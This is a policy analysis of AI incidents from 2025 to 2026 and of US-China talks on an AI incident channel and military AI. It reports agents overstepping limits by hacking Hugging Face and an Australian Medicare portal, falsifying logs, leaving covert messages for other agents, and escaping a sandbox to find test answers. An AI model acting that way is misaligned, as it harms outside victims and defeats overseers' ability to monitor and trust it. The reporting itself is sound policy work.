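Since September 2025, AI systems have broken into companies and at least one government website, and officials have had to respond. These cases differ from simulated crises, in which the designers decide what goes wrong and the players know that nobody will get hurt. They give some evidence on whether AI failures cross borders, how quickly anyone recognises them and whether governments escalate. Most of the details come from the companies that built the systems, and those companies have reasons to present themselves well.

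### Espionage with an American model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers. Someone was using it to try to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the campaign and banning accounts. It also warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* notes.

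Anthropic disclosed the campaign two months later, on 13 November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. This was misuse rather than loss of control, because people chose the targets.

Outsiders could not easily check who was behind the attack. Only Anthropic had seen the attackers' accounts, and some security researchers complained that its report left out the technical traces that such reports usually include. Beijing usually responds to hacking accusations by saying that China opposes all cyber-attacks and that accusers should produce evidence, which is easier to say when a company keeps its evidence private.

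Washington did not publicly retaliate, though a House committee asked Amodei to testify. Trump and Xi had agreed on a trade truce two weeks before the announcement. In December the Financial Times reported that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over a different hacking campaign to protect the truce. American restraint may therefore have had more to do with trade than with AI. The two governments also spy on each other constantly, and neither usually treats it as a reason for a crisis.

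### Alarm over a model that had attacked nobody

Claude Mythos Preview worried both governments in spring 2026 without causing any known harm. Anthropic kept the model from general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Sullivan said that until then the Trump administration had not seemed very interested in talking to China about AI.

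This is a more hopeful precedent than Chernobyl, because a demonstration of what a model can do may be enough to get officials talking. Governments agreed to report nuclear accidents only after the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

But the same demonstration gives a rival reason to speed up. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". A Chinese official who felt the same way might want a hotline, but would surely also want China to have a model like Mythos. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of approving this. Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they see the race as winner-take-all. The alarm over Mythos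 made officials more willing to set up a hotline, a much smaller step than agreeing to limit what either country builds.

### Tests that reached real companies

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test of hacking skills they were taking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring required more, so the attack did not raise their scores. Over the next two days, the agents got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

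Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had also reported the break-in to the police. It did not know which model was behind the agent, and its investigators could hardly have guessed the motive. OpenAI came forward five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Both companies are American, and a Chinese ministry would have had less reason to believe that OpenAI had meant no harm.

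OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and leave messages for other agents. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that meant, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and the days OpenAI took to notice the attack.

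Other developers had similar accidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during faulty tests going back to April. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports Meta's admission in August that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation after a test mistakenly gave it internet access. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini reached the systems of three companies during a test in May, but the article is weak evidence for such a serious claim.

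Several of these accidents happened in tests run by Irregular, a company that checks models for AI developers. In one, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, the name of an invented target happened to match a real web address, and the model attacked the real site. The hospital case starts with a similar mistake. OpenAI also disclosed an incident during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately left the internet connection on. So a government agency can cause this kind of accident too, and a foreign victim would find it very hard to believe that a state's hacking test had hit it by mistake.

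Outsiders sometimes find an incident before the company discloses it. In early September, researchers published a report on about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The agents had used the site as a message board. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

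TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents. The company was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of records. The agents had also visited websites of the US Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education. Moon's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (2026) describes this in stronger terms than the Associated Press's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), which says the agents interacted with the sites in unexpected ways. The count of organisations is a poor measure of harm because it includes everything from serious break-ins to odd visits.

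### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited a website where Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, publishes statistics. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. The incident may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

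*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the timeline, based on documents that a minister later tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody at the agency responsible for Medicare noticed the email until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

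OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the breach, from early on 19 June to 10 September, Australian time. The usual figure of 84 days, given in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, counts from 18 June, the American date of the break-in. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days, and knew for at least 29 days before telling the government.

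Albanese complained to Sam Altman and called the situation unacceptable, and the government raised the possibility of legal consequences. But his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agents' visits to three other health and crime websites looked entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and asked why its own systems had missed the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI later agreed the breach might never have been discovered without its email.

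Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The convention that followed Chernobyl is based on the same idea. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon also told the inquiry OpenAI had warned New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. If so, much of the earlier delay came from poor monitoring and bad habits, both of which a company can fix.

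Australia's response was calm and fairly sensible. Australia is also an American ally that wants investment from American AI companies, and it heard the explanation before it noticed any attack.

### What a channel could do with such delays

| Incident | OpenAI did not know | OpenAI knew but had not told the victim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the first break-in, or 7 from the end of the attack | Up to 1 day | Up to 10 days |
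| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| New South Wales | Not separated | Not separated | Within 48 hours, according to OpenAI |

The company in the hospital case calls Washington five days after its accident, which now looks optimistic. An incident channel can carry only what one of the governments knows, so it could not have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare delay. It might have shortened the next 29, but only if the law had required OpenAI to tell American officials. It could also have cut most of the nine days that the news took to reach the Australian prime minister's office, because the message would have gone to an official expecting such messages instead of a public inbox.

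The dangerous period begins when the victim learns of an attack and ends when it gets a believable explanation, so the longest delay is not always the most dangerous. In the Medicare case there was no such period. Nobody in Canberra knew in July that anything had happened, so nobody there was tempted to retaliate. At Hugging Face the period lasted at least five days, from 16 to 21 July, even though OpenAI told the company almost as soon as it found out.

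During those five days, a victim's government could use the channel to ask where the attack came from. If Hugging Face had been Chinese and Beijing had called on 16 July to ask whether an American system was responsible, American officials would not have known. They could honestly have said that no agency had ordered an attack, but that a company might have caused one by accident and they were checking. They would then have needed the power to make every frontier developer search its records quickly. Hugging Face's public announcement did not produce an answer for four days, and OpenAI made the connection only after a separate alert on its own network, though it needed about a day once it started looking.

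Officials also have to decide which incidents warrant a call. Triolo suggested to VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Judging by 2026, that rule could produce dozens of messages a year. Kyle Chan's threshold of serious physical or economic harm would have covered few, if any, of the accidents described here. The lower threshold seems better at first because officials would get practice with small cases, though they might also start to ignore the messages.

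Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests beginning with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She points out that the people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the authority in a crisis. For example, Kwon explained that OpenAI's staff sent the Medicare email to technical people because they thought of the breach as a technical matter, but the political decision belonged to somebody who had not heard of the breach.

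### Chinese systems

The best-known Chinese case is much milder than the American ones. In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American research firm, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing AI systems. The model was not supposed to have internet access, but a gap in the sandbox let it go online. It looked up the answers to its test and stopped there. It did not hack anyone, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. The research firm's chief executive called this gaming the test, not a technical exploit.

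The American agents did far more damage, but most ran on unreleased models or with safeguards that the testers had deliberately lowered. Kimi K3 was already public, and the researchers warned that hostile users could exploit it. Moonshot did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. An American company ran the test and set up the faulty sandbox, so the case is not evidence of how Moonshot tests its own models.

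DeepSeek's warning that agents can be untrustworthy shows concern but does not document an incident. Mint also reports that some Chinese agents have behaved deceptively, as American ones have. It adds that Chinese companies are putting far more money into agents and that even people without technical training have been eager to try them. As more people use more agents, there will probably be more accidents, whichever country makes the models.

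On paper, Chinese companies have to report faster than American ones. China's national rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. It is less clear whether a developer must report an agent that breaks into someone else's system abroad. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its law counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified.

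Under the Chinese rules, incident reports go to officials, who do not have to publish them. The short list of known Chinese incidents could therefore mean that Chinese agents are less capable, that Chinese companies run fewer risky tests, or that the public does not hear about the accidents. OpenAI's record looks worse partly because OpenAI searched its files and published what it found. Beijing may also learn less than its reporting deadlines suggest, since local officials in Wuhan were reluctant to pass on bad news despite a 24-hour rule.

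### Suspicion about each other's models

In 2026 China's national database of software flaws listed what it described as a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model, Xiao writes. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and the word usually implies intent, but an ordinary flaw can look much the same from outside. Xiao does not endorse the claim, and her article gives no evidence that would settle it. Separately, Anthropic has accused Alibaba's Qwen team of distilling Claude on a large scale.

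American officials have made their own accusations. In June 2025 a senior State Department official said DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence operations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips and of distilling American models. These charges concern who benefits from a model and how its developer built it. They do not show that a Chinese model has carried out an attack on the United States, though someone could use one to do so. Washington has also considered security reviews of Chinese models, and Bessent has suggested sanctions on the companies that make them.

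If Anthropic was right, Chinese hackers used an American model in the espionage campaign of 2025, so the model's nationality would have misled investigators. In a crisis, officials would still be tempted to infer the attacker's nationality from the model's name, because it may be the first solid fact they have.

Xiao fears that such measures and countermeasures will undermine the dialogue that both governments say they want. So far they have used bans, reviews and threats of sanctions, the ordinary tools of a trade dispute. But a government that believes the other side has hidden a backdoor in its software will be less likely to accept that a break-in was an accident.

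### No confrontation so far

No known AI incident has caused a confrontation between the United States and China. Hugging Face went to the police, Australia set up a taskforce, and the US government did not publicly retaliate for the espionage campaign. The people responding did not escalate, which is somewhat reassuring because language models usually did in the simulated crises.

The record is weak evidence about the next incident, though. The accidents with publicly known victims hit mainly American, Australian and German targets. Nobody died, and the company involved usually admitted what had happened before any government accused another. The only case that set the United States and China against each other was deliberate espionage, which both have long-established habits for handling. The hospital case differs in all these respects.

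The number of incidents is also small. If ten separate incidents had each carried a 26% chance of causing a confrontation, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. Counting all 100 organisations that OpenAI notified as separate incidents would lower the 26% to about 3%, but those cases are not independent because they involve one company and similar mistakes. There are no known accidents in which one country's AI system killed people in the other, so a probability for that kind of accident cannot be calculated from past cases.

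The timing also helped, because Trump and Xi spent much of this period protecting a trade truce and preparing to meet, and both had reasons to overlook a provocation. The same break-in might have been harder to overlook in August 2022 or February 2023, when Beijing was refusing to talk to the American military. Governments can retaliate secretly, particularly on computer networks, so the public record may not include every response.

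## US-China talks and agreements on AI since 2023

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Their governments now speak of an AI dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding about military AI. How far these commit either side depends partly on who announced them and how. A signed text is hard to disown, but a government's own summary of a meeting commits only that government, and a minister's televised account of what the other president said in private commits nobody. In three years of talks, the two governments have published no signed bilateral agreement on AI.

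### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi put AI on the official agenda when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They signed nothing about AI, but each government announced separately that officials would hold talks on it. Two weeks earlier, both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

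Those officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Tarun Chhabra of the White House, who later testified for Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the delegations differed because the Americans wanted to manage the technology's risks, while Chinese officials saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change. China's technology ministries played only a supporting role.

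Afterwards, American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions. No second round took place before Biden left office. The two governments cooperated more at the United Nations in 2024. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The General Assembly adopted both non-binding resolutions without a vote.

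On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint text, but both governments included the point in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. The agreement covers only the decision to fire, so both countries remain free to use AI to detect incoming missiles or choose targets. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022, so only China's commitment was new.

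A month later, the two governments signed a five-year renewal of their agreement on scientific cooperation. It covers only basic research because Washington wanted to exclude AI and other sensitive technologies.

### A pause, then Beijing

Official talks on AI stopped when Trump returned to office in January 2025. When he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that October, Xi listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the areas where the two countries could work together. Fortune (2025) reported that Xi also said they should show the world their responsibility as major powers. The meeting produced a trade truce but no talks on AI.

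Xi Jinping opened his talks with Donald Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026 by asking whether the two countries could meet global challenges together, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Afterwards the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. MEXC noted at the time that the White House had not confirmed this, though Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. The White House's fact sheet that week presented the summit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

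China was the first to announce the dialogue. By July, the two governments were planning talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

By then, trade negotiators had taken over the AI talks from diplomats. Fudan University researchers saw this as practical because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel. They expected the change to make the talks focus more on trade questions such as export controls.

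Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry spokesman described the event more modestly, saying the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). He did not say what they had discussed.

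Having trade officials on both sides at least corrects the mismatch between the delegations at Geneva. But a treasury secretary and a vice-premier who handles tariffs are unlikely to know why an AI agent left its test network, or whom to ask. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI talks, but the trade teams have kept meeting through some bad disputes, so the Treasury may be better placed to run the line than the Pentagon.

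### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The White House released its fact sheet on Xi's visit late on Friday 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gave China's list the next day. The passages on AI compare as follows, with the American wording as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports it:

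| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" or "SI" | "AI" throughout, with no mention of an agreed name |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the talks | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
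| Warnings | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the two texts are so similar that officials must have worked on the wording together. The dialogue and the channel are therefore more firmly established than they were in May, when only China had announced anything. But neither text defines an incident or requires either government to report one. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

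Only Washington reports an agreement on the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about this, said it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, which is a polite way to avoid saying yes. Trump told reporters he wanted the change because "artificial" sounds fake.

The name could matter in a crisis, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an ordinary agent was not "SI". Most other writers reserve the term for far more capable systems. The terms of an emergency channel should rule out that argument.

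China's list does not mention American concerns about rare earths, the metals that electronics makers need, or a Chinese promise to buy American coal. The White House's list includes both, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. According to China's list, the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and in September it was still only an intention.

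The description of the relationship has also shifted a little. In May the White House referred to strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". China's September list puts "respect" first, which in Chinese diplomacy usually includes respect for Beijing's position on Taiwan.

The two presidents also described AI differently. Xi told Trump that the two largest AI powers were responsible for keeping AI under human control, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi report *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). Xi was making Xiao Qian's argument for great-power responsibility. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. In the same account, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it.

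Two days later, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. He said the United States led China by one to two years, well above Epoch AI's estimate of seven months. Both quotations may be accurate, since Trump seems willing to talk about AI risks as long as talking does not slow American companies.

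### What Bessent says happened in Shenzhen

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Xi agreed to this, the agreement goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

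China's account is more general. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This recommendation concerns AI as a whole and is very close to what Xi had said in September. The foreign ministry's account does not mention limits on military systems either, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding.

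The military understanding is so far an American claim that Beijing has not publicly confirmed. Bessent may well be right about the conversation, since leaders often agree to things that their officials leave out of the summary. But *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, from Taiwan's UDN, lists the officials who accompanied the two presidents and includes no defence minister or general from either side, so the armed forces that would have to follow the rule seem to have had no part in making it.

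Trump's own descriptions were looser. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's Hong Kong report, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He told Fox News that both countries wanted moderate safety rules, but not ones that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At a White House press conference he spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

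Bessent's version contains two different rules. One would require human involvement in "any" military decision by AI, which would forbid systems that navies have used for decades. The American Phalanx gun can fire on incoming missiles automatically because sailors would be too slow. The other would ban autonomy only in "major" actions, which would allow Phalanx and probably much more, including a cyber-attack that its planners considered minor. In the hospital case, retaliating against a port's scheduling system might not count as major.

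The word "involved" is just as vague. Centrum.cz asks whether one officer could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes has three seconds for each, and is involved only in a formal sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations. He thinks researchers should work out concrete cases in which an AI error starts or widens a war, before governments face a real one.

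Both armed forces have reasons to keep the rule vague. China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, Liao says. On 30 September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An obvious next step would be for both governments to publish identical wording, as they did after Lima.

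### The round due in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", which is arguably close to Hedley Bull's idea of great-power responsibility. Exchanging testing methods would be the most useful addition to the talks because it would involve people who understand the models.

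A week later the round had still not taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen two days after that, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials in November. One may have happened without an announcement, since China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the September talks, held during a trade round, only afterwards. If the Shenzhen conversation was meant to count as the November exchange, the dialogue has so far consisted of one known meeting of officials and a conversation of a few minutes between the presidents.

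Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Ahead of the summit, American agencies warned companies that they could lose their assets in China under new Chinese regulations if they obeyed American sanctions or export controls. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing Washington of double standards. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

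### What a working channel needs

When the presidents met in Shenzhen, officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report. Setting up a telephone number is easier than making the channel work. A warning helps only if the company tells its government, officials decide the incident is serious enough, someone with authority makes the call, that person is allowed to say what happened, and someone on the other side answers. If each of these five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, a warning would get through only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each worked 95% of the time, it would get through about three times in four.

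In the made-up example with a 1-in-200 chance of a crisis each year, a channel that works a third of the time would lower that chance to about 1 in 300. That is a worthwhile gain from such a modest measure. Most of the benefit depends on preparation inside each country.

| Requirement | United States | China | Agreed between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report | State rules such as California's 15-day deadline; no general federal duty | One to four hours for serious cybersecurity incidents; unclear for an agent that attacks systems abroad | Nothing public |
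| Threshold for a warning | None published | None published | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined |
| Named offices | Treasury leads the talks; staffing of the channel not public | A vice-premier leads the talks; staffing of the channel not public | Not public |
| Protection of secrets | No published rule for this channel | No published rule for this channel | Nothing public |
| Duty to answer | None published | None published | None published |

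The first row matters most in Washington, as OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach showed. Each government could fix its own rules without negotiating. Congress might object to a reporting duty meant to inform Beijing, though the American government would want the same information for its own use.

Two threshold levels may work better than one. An agent that has entered networks in the other country and could disrupt a hospital, bank or power company would justify an immediate call. Smaller intrusions could go into a monthly written exchange between technical staff, so that officials wouldn't get a call at night for every minor case.

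Named offices need staff who can understand the information they receive. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models, define thresholds and authorise a follow-up, the presidents' support produces "a channel rather than a process". The United States has CAISI, which tests models but does not manage crises. In 2025, China launched an AI safety association, a network of existing research institutions that lacks the powers of a ministry. Each side would need a duty officer who can reach both the technical experts and the leadership at any hour, since Saturday evening in Washington is Sunday morning in Beijing.

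A first warning can be useful without revealing how the model works or which flaw it exploited, so secrecy is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The most useful facts are the time of the incident, the network addresses the agent used, whether it is still running and how to block it. The two governments could agree in advance on a form for reporting these facts. They could also agree that a warning is not an admission of legal liability, which a company's lawyers would probably insist on.

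A rule for answering may be hardest for Beijing, given its record of ignoring military calls. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings, but nobody has said publicly what the recipient must do. A modest rule could require the recipient to confirm receipt within two hours and say what it knows within a day, even if the answer is "we do not know yet." Regular test calls would help, because answering a weekly call does not need a political decision. Operators test the Washington-Moscow line every hour.

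### Chips and copied models

During the talks, Washington kept tightening export controls, the main measure it uses against Chinese AI. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the tools to make them. New restrictions have often come close to a summit. The Biden administration tightened the chip rules four weeks before Woodside and extended them to advanced memory chips about two weeks after Lima. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's access again.

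The November rule also covers data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing chips. Supporters of export controls had long complained about this gap. If enforcing the rule requires data-centre operators to identify their customers, it may also make a runaway agent on rented servers somewhat easier to trace. Beijing is unlikely to welcome the rule, even with that benefit.

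Trump has also loosened the controls at times. In December 2025 he decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. Bessent says the H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy, and that China has ordered few because it wants to build its own. If so, permission to buy H200s is a weak reward for restraint. Washington would have to offer better chips or the tools to make them, which few American politicians would support.

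China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments helped draft the new restrictions, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen as he called Xi his friend, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi still kept the meeting friendly and let AI stay on the agenda, whereas Chinese officials had used the AI talks in Geneva to protest against American restrictions. The change may mean that Beijing now values the talks for themselves. Xi may also think a good relationship with Trump is his best chance of stopping further controls, as the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests in the same article.

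Accusations of copying make it harder for either side to share technical information. Asia Times (2026) reported that protecting intellectual property was expected to be a leading topic in September, alongside the risks of frontier models. An American official who thinks Chinese companies are distilling American models will hesitate to explain how one of those models failed. Asia Times also reported that many Chinese commentators were suspicious of Washington's motives, saying it wanted talks because it feared China was winning.

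Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, has made the problem worse by telling CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". The claim is false, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. It is worrying mainly because, if he believes it, he may dismiss a Chinese call about a runaway American agent.

Brookings lists other disputes that the dialogue will have to address, including open-source models and Chinese access to American models. The easiest way to protect the incident channel would be to keep it separate from these disputes, so that neither government could suspend warnings out of anger over chips. But so far the same officials handle AI risks, chips and tariffs, often at the same meetings.

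### A rival forum in Shanghai

China has also been building its own forum. In July 2025, three days after Trump published a plan to win the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea at an Asia-Pacific summit that autumn, two days after meeting Trump in Busan. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at its annual AI conference in July 2026.

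Trump rejects global bodies of this kind. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, VOA reports. On the same visit he told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on reasonable rules. The two positions are compatible if he objects to multilateral rules but not bilateral ones. A bilateral arrangement would be close to the "G2" that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua rejects, and it would leave Australia, for example, with no say in rules about agents that break into its websites.

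The Shanghai organisation competes mainly over standards and influence. Its members may adopt Chinese models along with Chinese ideas about how to test them, while American allies follow American practice. The two groups could then define a serious incident differently. Washington and Beijing could still warn each other, and the organisation could pass Chinese warnings on to its members. But Chinese officials may put more effort into a body they lead than into a dialogue that the next American president could abandon.

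### What unofficial talks added

Experts kept talking between official meetings. The track 2 dialogue between Tsinghua and Brookings continued through both the balloon affair and Trump's return, and its members produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is useful because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so an American who offers to discuss accidents may appear to be offering to discuss espionage.

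In 2023 staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, months before the official talks there. In March 2024 leading Western and Chinese computer scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves without human approval and carrying out serious cyber-attacks on their own. In 2026 OpenAI's agents came close to carrying out such an attack. The scientists could not enforce their red lines, and neither government adopted them.

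Diplomats use the term track 1.5 for talks that officials join in a private role or alongside experts. One such dialogue, held in Beijing in August 2026, had AI on its agenda and included the Asia Society among the American participants, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). It gave both sides a chance to try out ideas a few weeks before the official talks.

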